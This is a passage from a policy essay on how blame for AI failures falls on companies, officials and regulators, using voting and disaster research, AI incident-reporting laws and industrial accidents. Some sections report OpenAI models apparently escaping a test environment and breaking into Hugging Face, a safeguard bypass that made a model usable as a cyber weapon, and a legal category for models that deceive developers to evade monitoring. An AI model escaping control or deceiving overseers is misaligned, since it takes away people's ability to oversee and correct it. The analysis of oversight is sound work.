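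The surveys and the election results are compatible if most preparedness spending goes unnoticed. Healy and Malhotra found no extra reward for large projects, but this doesn't rule out the explanation, because an expensive flood-control scheme can be as obscure as a cheap one and they had no measure of news coverage. They also describe Project Impact, a federal programme of the late 1990s that gave 57 communities grants for preparedness and involved local businesses and leaders. Between 1996 and 2000, the vote share of the Democrats, who then held the presidency, changed by 1.9 points more in their favour in those communities' counties than elsewhere. The communities were not a random sample, so this is only weak evidence that publicity can earn votes for prevention.

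### Seeing the harm, the cause and the response

An AI failure can be hidden in more ways than a levee project can. The public may not know that harm occurred, what caused it, or what anyone did about it, and learning any of these can increase or reduce blame.

In the ambulance case, some stroke patients would have died even if help had come on time. A family that knew only about its own relative's death might attribute it to bad luck. If the state announced that forty ambulances had arrived late in ten days, the family would have reason to look for someone to blame. But information about harm can also reduce blame. If people had heard rumours of hundreds of deaths, a reliable count of three deaths would make the company look less negligent.

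Knowing the cause mostly changes who gets the blame. In July 2026, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, detected and stopped an intrusion into its systems. KQED reports that this was days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing of AI models. Someone who heard about the break-in then might have blamed human hackers or Hugging Face's security. Once OpenAI's role was known, they had more reason to blame OpenAI. Knowing the cause can also clear the party behind an incident, if the cause was something nobody could reasonably have foreseen.

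A visible response usually helps. Healy and Malhotra found that relief paid directly to individuals won votes, but spending on shared needs such as debris removal did not. Voters may notice a cheque more easily than a cleared road, or they may just prefer cash. But people also notice a bad response. The federal government sent more than $94.8 billion in relief to the Gulf Coast after Katrina, yet the president's party lost heavily in 2006 and 2008. Healy and Malhotra suggest that voters remembered early coverage of the bungled rescue effort. That is plausible, but the party had other troubles in those years, including the Iraq war and a financial crisis.

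### How honest reporting can look like failure

Detecting and disclosing failures are part of a good response, but they also make more harm visible. Suppose AI Company A has 20 serious failures in a year, finds 18 and reports them all, while AI Company B has 40, finds 20 and reports 5. Anyone who counts only reports will think Company A is more than three times as bad, although it had half as many failures and found a larger share of them.

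To correct the mistake, people would need to know how many failures each company missed or concealed, which they can't see. A long list of reports could mean a dangerous product or a careful company. Independent inspections and a common definition of what companies must report would help people tell the difference.

A company can therefore save money by hiding a failure. Suppose that reporting a failure costs a company $1 million in lost business, while hiding it costs $3 million if someone else reveals it. Hiding it is cheaper on average if the chance of discovery is below one in three. Studies of companies that announce their own crises suggest that early disclosure may earn some trust, but this company would weigh that trust against the chance of losing nothing. Fines for failing to report, outside inspections and whistleblower protection make concealment less attractive.

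### What AI companies have to report

New laws require developers of the most capable AI models (frontier models) to report some failures. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) was the first such law in the United States. According to *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, AI changes so quickly that early rules may be bad, but waiting is dangerous. The law therefore leaves companies to manage their own risks while giving the government evidence to check their claims.

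SB 53 covers four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm. The explainer *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* gives the threshold as more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.
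- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to draw out such behaviour.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act uses much the same categories but sets a shorter deadline. Illinois has also passed a law that includes incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The European Union's AI Act defines a serious incident more broadly, to include death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights.

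| Law | Applies from | Who receives reports | Deadline | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | January 2026 | California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | An annual summary from 2027, without company names |
| RAISE Act | January 2027 | A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | An annual report from that office |
| EU AI Act, for the most powerful general-purpose models | August 2025 | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay" | No routine publication of reports |

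Both American laws shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. In California, the urgent warning goes to the police or another suitable authority, and the usual 15 days run from the discovery of the incident, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). New York's 72 hours start when the company determines that an incident has occurred, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips. A company that investigates slowly could therefore still report long after the incident.

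These laws mainly inform governments. California's incident reports are exempt from its public records law, though the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) notes that officials may share them with the legislature, the governor and the federal government. Even those readers may get redacted versions if a company says the reports contain trade secrets, according to the news outlet CalMatters (2025).

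Secrecy keeps details of security flaws from attackers and spares companies bad publicity that might discourage them from looking hard for problems. But an annual summary that doesn't name companies can't help customers choose between them or let voters judge how officials handled a particular warning. If that warning later leaks, the officials will find it hard to claim they didn't know about the problem.

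The company in the ambulance case would probably not have had to report anything under either American law. Both apply only to frontier developers, and three deaths are far below the threshold for a catastrophe. The EU Act treats systems that sort emergency calls as high-risk. Once its rules for such systems apply, a provider will have to tell a national authority about a death within ten days of learning of it.

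### Would any law have required OpenAI to disclose the attack?

Helen Toner directs Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and once sat on OpenAI's board. In *The Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time* (2026), Toner writes that the public knew of the attack only because both companies chose to disclose it. No existing policy on frontier models would have required anyone to alert the public or even a government body. Toner argues that these policies miss an important danger because regulators concentrate on the release of new models, although companies use their most advanced systems internally before releasing them.

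A deputy director of California's Office of Emergency Services said at a hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under the state's AI safety law (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The Institute for Law & AI also concludes that three of the law's four categories do not apply. The attack killed or injured nobody, and it did not cause $1 billion of damage.

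The category about deception is harder to rule out. OpenAI's models escaped a test environment, which could count as getting around the developer's controls. But a prosecutor would also have to show that the models deceived OpenAI and materially increased the risk of a catastrophe. OpenAI could reply that it was testing the models' hacking ability at the time, though the counter-argument is that such a test isn't designed to make models escape. The Institute for Law & AI thinks the attack may have met some of these conditions, but is much less sure about the category as a whole.

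New York's law was not yet in force, and its similar definitions would probably have excluded the attack anyway. If so, the shorter reporting deadline would not have applied.

Toner's claim is less certain for Europe. The EU's duty to report serious incidents already applied in July 2026, and the accompanying code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. The Act exempts testing before a model goes on the market, but one of the two models was already public. OpenAI therefore arguably had a duty to tell the AI Office, though it could argue that the exemption covers the whole test, or that the break-in did not cause the kinds of serious harm the Act lists. None of these laws would have required OpenAI to tell the public.

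California also receives some information about internal use. Large developers must send the state government summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, by default every three months, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. These summaries are confidential and describe what a company thinks might go wrong, so they can't replace reports of actual incidents. Toner proposes going further by regularly running the tests now required before release on the best models inside each company.

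In August, OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reports that OpenAI wanted developers to monitor for conduct that could breach another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. The change would cover attacks like the one on Hugging Face, but it might not cover a model that damaged another company's systems without exposing confidential information.

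The attack also drew attention to California Governor Gavin Newsom's earlier veto of a broader AI safety bill, which came before he signed SB 53. Pho reports that Scott Wiener, the state senator behind both bills, called choosing the narrower law a mistake. Most voters had little reason to think about the veto until a failure showed what the narrower law left out.

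## What difference does a declared emergency make?

The studies of weather and voting treat a disaster declaration as the president's response to a disaster, although the declaration itself does not repair any damage. By declaring a disaster, the president releases federal money, tells the public that the damage is serious, and makes the federal government partly responsible for the recovery. These effects usually occur together, so it is hard to know which of them voters reward. This matters for AI because a declaration would release little money after most AI failures, but an official might still want to make one.

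### From request to declaration

Berlemann, Eckmann and Eurich (2024), in *Make it Burn?*, describe the American procedure, which normally runs as follows:

1. The governor decides that the damage is more than the state can handle and contacts the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA).
2. Local, state and FEMA officials assess the damage in each county together.
3. The governor sends the president a request, with the assessment and an account of what the state has already done.
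4. FEMA advises the president, who can approve the request, refuse it, or approve it for some counties only.
5. After a refusal, the governor has 30 days to appeal. After an approval, residents have 60 days to apply for help.

FEMA uses a financial benchmark to judge whether a state needs help. *A New Politics of Federal Disaster Declarations?* (Rumbach, 2026) puts the 2026 benchmark at $1.94 of damage per resident, so a state of 3 million people would normally need more than $5.82 million of damage to qualify. The president can ignore both the benchmark and FEMA's advice, and doesn't have to explain the decision.

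This division of work can lead to disputes over blame, but the joint assessment gives voters some independent evidence of whether a refusal was reasonable. In April 2011, for example, Governor Rick Perry of Texas requested a declaration for 252 of the state's 254 counties after severe fires. President Obama first refused the whole request and later approved 45 counties, which started a fierce political fight.

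### What presidents gain from declaring

Presidents seem to have used this freedom with elections in mind. *Political Disaster* (Reeves, 2011) analysed about 900 weather-related declarations between 1981 and 2004, and measured each state's competitiveness by the losing party's average share of the vote in the last three presidential elections. From 1989 onwards, the expected number of declarations was 1.4 a year in a state where the loser had averaged 48.5%, compared with 0.7 in an otherwise identical state where the loser had averaged 26.5%. Presidents also declared about 45% more disasters in the fourth year of a term than in the first.

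This pattern did not exist before 1989. In November 1988, Congress passed the Stafford Act, which gave presidents more money to distribute and more discretion over it. But Ronald Reagan left office two months later, so a change in how presidents governed could also explain the difference.

Reeves then found that in presidential elections from 1984 to 2004, each declaration between January and election day was associated with a statewide gain of 1.29 percentage points for the president's party. In a version of the model where each extra declaration counts for less, the first was associated with a gain of 2.2 points and the second with 0.9. In a two-party race, a gain of 1.29 points changes the margin by about 2.6 points, which is enough to decide a close state.

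The size of this reward is doubtful. It is more than twice what Gasper and Reeves found in individual counties, even though a statewide figure includes many people who live far from the disaster. The statewide model also doesn't adjust separately for each election year, so if popular presidents happened to declare more disasters, the estimate would include votes they would have won anyway.

A 2023 study by Gallagher, which Berlemann and colleagues cite, raises a more general doubt. Gallagher argues that the studies by Healy and Malhotra and by Gasper and Reeves found rewards for relief mainly because of how they handled missing records in the national database of storm damage. This criticism doesn't apply to Reeves's statewide estimate, but only because that estimate leaves out damage altogether.

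Research on more recent elections partly supports both the attentive and the partisan accounts. *Natural Disasters and Electoral Consequences* (Choi, Noy and Sedai, 2025) compares counties across the presidential elections from 1996 to 2020. Severe disasters reduced the vote for the president's party, and declarations recovered much of the loss, especially in urban areas politically aligned with the president. But alignment drove voters' reactions more consistently than declarations did. Although disasters also lowered turnout moderately, Choi and colleagues conclude that incumbents lose mainly because voters switch sides, not because their supporters stay at home.

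### Do voters reward the money or the signal?

Unlike elections, opinion polls can track reactions month by month. Berlemann and colleagues used 887,540 interviews from Gallup's daily polling during Obama's presidency and matched each person's postcode to maps of 1,491 wildfires. A fire alone did not change Obama's approval. People in burned areas whose county had received a declaration in the past year were 4.3 percentage points more likely to approve of him.

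The estimated gain in approval was 3.4 points in the first six months, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero, and nearly 5 points between seven and 18 months. After that it disappeared. Berlemann and colleagues suggest that people reacted once the aid had reached them. If people had been responding to the declaration as a signal, approval should have risen as soon as Obama made it. The timing is only weak evidence, though, because the early and later estimates are too uncertain to establish that they differ.

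Refusing aid had no clear effect on Obama's approval. The estimated loss was 1.1 points, but only 450 respondents lived in burned areas of states whose requests he had refused, and the margin of error includes a loss of about 4 points. FEMA also records refusals by state, so some of these people may have lived in counties for which nobody had requested aid. For refusals between seven and 18 months old, the estimated loss was 5 to 6 points, close to statistical significance. The study is therefore poor evidence that presidents can refuse aid without losing approval.

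Berlemann and colleagues also conclude that independents produced the whole gain from declarations. Approval rose by 7.4 points among independents, 4.3 among Democrats and 1.6 among Republicans, and only the rise among independents was statistically significant. Independents probably do react more than Republicans, who rarely approved of Obama whatever he did. But the estimate for Democrats is too uncertain to conclude that they did not react at all.

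### Refusals and delays in 2025 and 2026

President Trump's second term looks like a good test of how people react to refusals. By 29 October 2026, he had issued 96 major disaster declarations and refused at least 33 requests after extreme weather, according to a running count by the Revolving Door Project (2025), an advocacy group that strongly criticises the administration. That is roughly one refusal in four decisions. Rumbach puts the average refusal rate between 2010 and 2023 at 16%, although it reached 29% in 2015.

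Nineteen of the refusals went to Democratic governors, nine to Republican governors and five to tribal governments. These totals can't establish bias, because Democratic governors may have made more requests or weaker ones. Individual cases are stronger evidence. FEMA calculates the ratio of a disaster's damage to the wealth of the people affected, and presidents had always approved aid to individuals when this ratio exceeded 12.5. Two storms around Chicago in 2025 had ratios of 39 and 71, and Trump refused aid for both. The next year he turned down requests from four north-eastern states whose snowstorm damage was above FEMA's benchmark.

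On days when Trump refused aid to Illinois, Maryland and Vermont, he announced aid to Alaska and North Dakota and mentioned that he had won them three times. This differs from the favouritism Reeves found, which was towards competitive states. Alaska and North Dakota are not competitive, and Trump refused aid several times to Arizona, which is. Rumbach cautioned early in 2026 that there was too little data to tell partisanship from a general wish to make states pay for their own disasters.

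The delays were often long. Kentucky waited 111 days for approval after a winter storm, and the Pueblo of Acoma in New Mexico waited 251 days, including an initial refusal and an appeal. If voters reward help they have actually received, a declaration this late may win little support before an election.

Many of the declarations also came with less aid than the governor had requested. In all but one of the 96, Trump withheld some type of aid or left out some places, and he had approved no new grants to reduce future damage since March 2025. Researchers who count each of these as a full declaration will confuse the value of the announcement with the value of the money. Comparing places where Trump approved different kinds of aid would help separate the two.

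All these figures describe the president's decisions and don't measure the public's reaction. Voters in Illinois and Maryland already opposed Trump by wide margins, so he had few votes to lose there. His party's losses in the 2026 midterms had many other possible causes. On 30 October FEMA stopped listing pending requests in its daily briefing, so voters will find it harder to learn that their state is waiting unless the governor tells them.

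### Covid-19 lockdowns

The first Covid-19 lockdowns come closer to an emergency declaration without financial aid, although many governments also paid wages or supported businesses. Governments announced that the danger was serious and restricted daily life, causing great hardship to the people they were protecting. *The Effect of COVID-19 Lockdowns on Political Support* (Bol, Giani and colleagues, 2021) compared western Europeans who answered a survey just before their country's lockdown with those who answered just after. The second group trusted the government more and were more willing to vote for the party of the prime minister or president.

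The lockdowns may not have caused this. *Political Trust during the Covid-19 Pandemic* (Schraff, 2021) found that trust in the Netherlands was already rising before the lockdown as infections climbed, and attributed the increase to fear. *Crisis Signaling* (De Vries, Bakker and colleagues, 2021) found that Italy's lockdown raised support for governments in other European countries. Voters in those countries can hardly have been rewarding their own leaders for Italy's decision.

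The gains did not last long. In Britain, trust rose around the start of the first lockdown in March 2020 and then fell over the following months. Trust also rose and fell in Sweden, which never imposed a lockdown like its neighbours'. People seem to rally behind a government when a frightening threat comes from outside. A government that had approved a faulty AI system could expect less of that support, because people could see it as one cause of the threat.

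### A chemical fire in Ohio

On 3 February 2023, a Norfolk Southern freight train carrying vinyl chloride and other chemicals derailed and caught fire in East Palestine, Ohio. Officials evacuated people living nearby, and three days later crews deliberately burned the vinyl chloride to prevent an explosion. Nobody died, but residents feared for their health and the value of their homes. FEMA told Ohio it did not qualify for disaster aid, then agreed to send a team to help.

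Governor Mike DeWine, a Republican, requested a disaster declaration in July. Norfolk Southern was paying for the clean-up and helping residents, but DeWine wanted federal aid available in case the company stopped. President Joe Biden did not grant the request. In September he ordered FEMA to appoint a recovery coordinator and look for unmet needs. He also said his administration would continue to hold the company accountable.

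The law covers any fire "regardless of cause", so the human cause did not rule out a declaration. But a solvent company was already responsible for the bill, and federal disaster aid is not supposed to pay for losses that someone else has covered. A declaration could have made it look as though taxpayers were bailing out the railway, while withholding one let critics say that Biden had abandoned the town. Officials would face the same choice after a serious failure by a rich AI company.

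Biden's order on East Palestine put someone in charge without releasing disaster aid, so it would be a useful case for separating the effects of these two parts of a declaration. Researchers can't use votes there to separate them, because the area was already strongly Republican and Biden withdrew from the 2024 election.

### What could an official declare after an AI failure?

American law allows several kinds of declaration. In the U.S. Code, *Title 42* defines major disasters and emergencies, and *Title 6* defines significant cyber incidents. A president can also declare a national emergency under a 1976 law that sets out a procedure but does not define the term.

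| Declaration | Who decides | What it covers | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major disaster | The president | Natural catastrophes, and severe fires, floods or explosions from any cause | Aid for residents and public repairs |
| Emergency | The president | Any occasion when states need federal help to save lives or protect property, health or safety | More limited aid, normally up to $5 million |
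| National emergency | The president | No fixed definition | Special powers from other laws |
| Significant cyber incident | The secretary of homeland security | Incidents likely to cause demonstrable harm to national security, the economy, public confidence or public health | Federal coordination and a response fund, for 120 days at a time |

The deaths in the ambulance case would not count as a major disaster. They might fit the broad definition of an emergency, but the state would hardly need federal help, because it could switch off the system and bring back its dispatchers. A declaration would be easier to justify if an AI failure caused an explosion at a chemical plant. It would also be easier if the failure cut off electricity, since President Bush issued declarations for the 2003 blackout in the north-east and Midwest.

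The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models might not have qualified for a cyber declaration, because the secretary must also find that existing resources are probably insufficient, and Hugging Face had stopped the intrusion itself. Even if the secretary declared an incident, the published notice could not name an affected company. Congress would learn who was responsible, if anyone knew, but the public might learn only that something serious had happened.

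National emergencies give the president more power over companies. NPR's *President Trump is testing the limits of emergency powers again* (2025) reports that the Brennan Center, a progressive law and policy organisation, counted 150 powers that Congress has given presidents for emergencies, most of them never used. The Center for American Progress and another advocacy group proposed applying one emergency law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, to AI. That law deals with threats from abroad, so it would not obviously help with an American company's faulty update.

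Declaring an emergency over AI may also fail to convince people that the danger is unusual if they have heard of many other recent declarations. According to *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule* (Goitein, 2025), Trump declared nine national emergencies in the first eight months of his second term, almost all to get around Congress on policies such as tariffs and immigration.

### Withdrawing a model without an emergency

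The government took its most drastic action against an AI model in 2026 without declaring an emergency. On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, to stop all foreign nationals from using its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, according to *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026).

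Commerce used export controls, which normally govern the sale of sensitive goods and technology abroad. It can send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately and without public consultation, as *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains. It had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig (2026), describes Commerce's action as the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

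It is unclear whether the law allows this. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that someone who types a question into Fable receives an answer, not the model, so Anthropic may not have exported any technology. Using emergency economic powers instead would have been even harder to justify, partly because those powers don't cover "informational materials".

The order differed from a disaster declaration in almost every way that could affect blame. It released no money and followed no reported harm. The government did not publish the letter or its reasons, and the official in charge of export controls later told Congress that no other agency had reviewed the decision or needed to (S&P Global, 2026). The public therefore had no official assessment to compare with the decision, though it usually has one after a flood.

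The two sides gave competing accounts. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said that a trusted partner had found a way around Fable's safeguards that made the model usable as a cyber weapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the method had revealed only minor, known vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find. It apologised to customers for the disruption but blamed the government's "misunderstanding". Customers could see what they had lost but not the danger that was supposed to justify it, which makes it harder for officials to get credit for preventing harm.

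Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted Congress to set a fair and transparent process. On 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in certain emergencies (Roll Call, *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). By late November, neither this bill nor similar proposals in California had become law. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, warns that it is still unclear who would order a shutdown and what would justify one.

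Klonick (2026), in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out and the Hype That Followed*, objects for a different reason. A kill switch is a remedy for a machine that is too powerful, and Klonick says OpenAI described the attack in those terms. Klonick thinks the company was careless with its safeguards and testing, and would prefer mandatory reports, independent audits and liability for harm to others.

A power to shut down models would also change whom people can reasonably blame. At present, an official who doesn't stop a dangerous AI system can often say that no law gave them the authority. The Kill Switch Act would give the secretary of homeland security that authority, so the secretary would have to explain why a shutdown came too late or why it was necessary at all.

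## How is blame divided between a company and its regulator?

Most of the evidence about blame and elections comes from storms and floods. Industrial accidents are closer to AI failures, because a company created the hazard and expected to profit from it, while a public body was responsible for supervising the company. Officials can therefore blame the company, an option they don't have after a storm. After the East Palestine derailment, for instance, President Biden promised to hold the railway accountable. But critics can also find more fault with officials, who may have approved the equipment, skipped an inspection or let the company inspect itself.

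### Natural and man-made disasters

People seem to react differently to a disaster when they think someone caused it. Natural disasters often bring communities together, while man-made ones usually lead to blame and conflict, according to CARISMAND's *Natural disasters encourage solidarity while technological disasters create a rigid community* (2018), a summary of earlier research. People also tend to see the outcomes of man-made hazards as worse, according to a companion summary, *The impact and consequences of man-made disasters as compared to natural hazards*.

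Real disasters differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of their cause, but experimenters can vary the cause alone. The Association for Psychological Science's *Donate to Help?* describes experiments in which some participants read about a natural disaster, such as a tropical storm, and others read about one caused by people, such as corrupt officials who had built substandard dams. People were less willing to donate when humans had caused the disaster. This finding concerns help for victims and doesn't show how people divide blame between a company and a government.

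Early ratings of the American government were similar after a hurricane and an oil spill. Pew Research Center's *Oil Spill Seen as Ecological Disaster; Government, BP Responses Faulted* (2010) found that 54% of Americans rated the federal response to that year's Gulf of Mexico spill as only fair or poor, compared with 58% just after Hurricane Katrina. But fewer people faulted the president after the spill. While 67% had said George W. Bush could have done more to speed up the response to Katrina, 47% said so of Barack Obama. With only two events, it is impossible to separate the effect of a disaster's cause from the effect of the response's quality, and the response to Katrina was notoriously slow.

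Beliefs about which accidents are preventable also change over time. Soon after the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil off Alaska in 1989, 74% of Americans said such spills were unavoidable if the country was to have enough energy. In May 2010, only 41% said so. Under the Path Model of Blame, people have little reason to blame anyone for an accident they think nobody could have prevented, so similar accidents a generation apart could bring very different amounts of blame.

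### Does hiring a company protect politicians?

Governments often pay private companies to run public services. In his work on blame avoidance, Christopher Hood suggested that this lets politicians pass on some of the blame when a service fails. *Citizens' Blame of Politicians for Public Service Failure*, by James, Jilke and colleagues, tested the idea on 1,000 people in England. Participants imagined living in a place called Normaltown and saw three photographs of its badly damaged streets. On average, they rated the streets below 9 out of 100. They then read one of four descriptions of who managed the repairs and said how much they blamed the local politicians.

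| What participants read | Average blame of politicians (0 to 100) |
|---|---|
| Nothing about who managed the service | 75.4 |
| A unit inside the local government managed it | 76.4 |
| A private company managed it under contract | 77.9 |
| The politicians managed it themselves | 80.6 |

Politicians got 4.2 points less blame when they delegated the service to a unit inside the local government than when they managed it themselves. They got 2.7 points less when they hired a company, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. Neither arrangement reduced blame below the level among people who had read nothing about who ran the service. James and colleagues suggest that any mention of who runs a service may prompt people to think about who is at fault. They also suspect that English voters blamed the politicians for choosing a private company.

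The experiment was too small to show whether delegation inside government reduces blame more than contracting does. Neither the effect of contracting nor the 1.5-point difference between the two effects could be distinguished from zero, and the margin of error for contracting includes a reduction of about 6 points.

Larger and later studies suggest that contracting out does help politicians avoid blame. Walker, James and colleagues (2024), in *A cross‐cultural replication of “citizens' blame of politicians for public service failure”*, repeated the experiment with 3,600 people, in its original Western setting and in Hong Kong and South Korea. This time contracting out to a private company reduced blame of politicians, although such shifts were typically weaker in East Asia. The replications conflict with the first study's conclusion but less so with its data, which had leaned in the same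 direction.

In an experiment with more than 1,500 Americans, Lee and Kim's *Where Do Citizens Place Blame for Service Delivery Failure* (2024) found that people blamed public bodies less for a failed service when a public-private partnership had run it. In another American experiment, Hung and Porumbescu asked 1,034 people about a service that treated some residents unfairly. Contracting out the service also moved some of the blame from the government to the contractor. Telling people that the unfairness had made the service more efficient did not change whom they blamed, so a governor who explained that removing the ambulance dispatchers had saved money might get no more sympathy.

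### Handing supervision to someone else

A regulator mainly supervises rather than providing a service such as street repairs. *Blame Attribution and Blame Shifting to International Organizations* (Sadeh, Bitton and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a national government can avoid blame for a bank failure by sharing bank supervision with the European Union (EU). In the study, 1,724 adults in Germany repeatedly chose between two imaginary political parties. The researchers randomly varied each party's description, including whether it was in government, whether taxpayers had just had to rescue a bank, and how much of the supervision the EU did.

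When only the German authority supervised the banks, a taxpayer-funded rescue reduced support for a governing party by 18.3 percentage points. When the EU had any role in supervision, support fell by 6.9 points. Parties outside government lost 6.7 points after a rescue if the EU was involved, but had no measurable loss if it was not. Sadeh and colleagues think the combination may turn people against the whole party system.

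In an earlier draft about the same experiment, *Bank-Supervision in the EU and Blame Attribution in Germany* (January 2025), Sadeh, Bitton and colleagues reported the opposite result, that governing parties lost more support when the EU dominated supervision. In the April draft, they find that EU supervision protects governing parties if any EU role counts as EU supervision. If they count only cases where the EU had at least an equal role, the protection is much smaller and not statistically significant. Some weakening is natural, because the comparison group then includes parties that already had a little EU protection. But if people were shifting blame to the EU, one would expect them to shift more when its role was larger. Because the finding reversed between drafts, the experiment is weak evidence for either view.

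The April draft also reports that people punished governing parties for a rescue if they didn't know the German bank regulator was independent of the government, while those who knew did not clearly do so. The researchers did not assign this knowledge at random, and better-informed people differ in many other ways, but the knowledge is a plausible reason why an independent regulator might protect a government from blame.

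### Hiring a company and supervising one

A government that hires a company to mend its roads pays that company and can replace it. The roads remain the government's job, so voters can fairly blame politicians for choosing a bad contractor. A regulator doesn't choose the companies it supervises, and they work for their own profit. It has to set or enforce rules, check that companies follow them and stop those that don't, while relying on the same companies for much of its information. A regulator can therefore say more easily than a government hiring a contractor that it lacked the capacity to prevent a failure, but it will find it harder to argue that prevention was someone else's duty.

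In the ambulance case, the state governor hired the company and the state health regulator supervised it. The experiments on contracting suggest that the governor might get slightly less blame because a private company sorted the calls, but they provide little evidence about blame for the regulator.

Some regulators let companies check their own products. This combines the two relationships, because the regulator has in effect hired the company to supervise itself. People might see this as a sensible use of the company's expertise until something goes wrong, and then as neglect. This suggests the hypothesis that blame starts with the company and reaches the regulator later, when inquiries show that the regulator ignored warnings or handed its duties to the company. Three major accidents provide a rough test.

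### Deepwater Horizon, 2010

On 20 April 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling for the oil company BP in the Gulf of Mexico, killed 11 workers. Oil poured from the well until July. The Minerals Management Service (MMS), part of the Interior Department, regulated offshore drilling.

People were harder on BP than on the government from the start, and the gap widened as the oil kept flowing. In polls for the Associated Press, disapproval of BP's handling of the spill rose from 49% in early May to 81% in mid-June, while disapproval of Obama's rose from 33% to 48%. By mid-August, a month after BP capped the well, disapproval of BP had fallen 17 points from its June level, though about two-thirds of people still disapproved. Disapproval of Obama had fallen only three points, which could be chance. BP presumably gained because it had stopped the leak, so people seem to have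 noticed the response.

Those polls measured opinion of the response to the spill. In mid-June, less than two months after the explosion, Gallup asked about blame for the spill itself. *Americans Now Divided on Who Should Lead Oil Spill Efforts* reports that 75% of Americans said BP deserved a great deal of blame. For the federal agencies that regulate drilling, 44% said a great deal and another 37% said a fair amount, so about four in five Americans put substantial blame on the regulators.

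The answers depended heavily on how pollsters asked the question. Gallup let people blame both BP and the regulators, and most did. A few days earlier, Fox News' *White House could have done more, moved faster on spill* reported a poll in which registered voters had to choose one culprit. In that poll, 58% chose BP for being unprepared, and only 7% chose the federal government for allowing the drilling. The Fox option was also about permitting drilling at all, which is a different complaint from regulating it badly.

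The national commission that Obama set up published its final report much later, in January 2011. The commission found that MMS left many critical decisions to the industry without reviewing them, and did not even require the pressure test that workers misread before the blowout (*Here's the section from the National Commission report on the MMS failure*, 2011). It also found that MMS inspectors and senior officials lacked the experience or training to oversee deepwater drilling (ISHN, *Another oil spill disaster likely without reforms, says commission*). Its co-chairman Bob Graham said that "our government let it happen" (KUNC, *Oil spill commission regulators were outmatched*, 2011).

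MMS also collected the government's income from drilling. Safety+Health's *Blame to go around* quotes the commission's view that this gave the agency "a built-in incentive to promote offshore drilling". The commission also blamed the industry, members of Congress and several administrations for resisting or failing to support stronger oversight. A regulator that can show it lacked money and staff may therefore shift some of the blame to the politicians who set its budget.

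All this was consistent with what most people already believed. *Americans Critical of Oil Spill Response; Keeping Close Tabs* (Morales, 2010) notes that by late May critics had accused the regulators of dangerously close ties to the industry. That week the Interior Department's inspector general reported that some MMS staff had accepted gifts from oil companies, and the head of the agency resigned. This news may have led people to blame the regulators more, but Gallup asked its question in June, after the news, so the answers can't show how much people blamed them before.

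Although many people blamed the regulators, 68% of the public approved in mid-June of increasing federal regulation of the oil industry. If that poll and Gallup's are comparable, at least 49% of the public must have both blamed the regulators and wanted more regulation. The spill also did little damage to Obama's overall approval, which Gallup (2010) found stayed close to the 48% it had averaged in the month before.

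Party loyalty affected ratings of the government more than ratings of the company. In Pew Research Center's early May poll, 71% of Republicans and 46% of Democrats rated the federal response as only fair or poor, while 59% of Republicans and 65% of Democrats rated BP's that way. If this pattern holds for AI, a company whose system fails can expect criticism from both parties, while the government can expect it mainly from its opponents.

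### The Boeing 737 MAX, 2018 and 2019

Two of Boeing's new 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a flight-control program repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single faulty sensor indicated that the plane was climbing too steeply. The program was not AI in the modern sense, but the case resembles an AI failure because the software acted on bad information and the pilots did not know enough about it to take over in time.

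After the first crash, in Indonesia in October 2018, attention was divided among Boeing, the airline's maintenance and the pilots. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which had certified the plane, let it keep flying but told airlines to remind pilots of a procedure for dealing with the problem. In December, FAA staff estimated that without a repair the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The public learned of this estimate a year later, at a congressional hearing.

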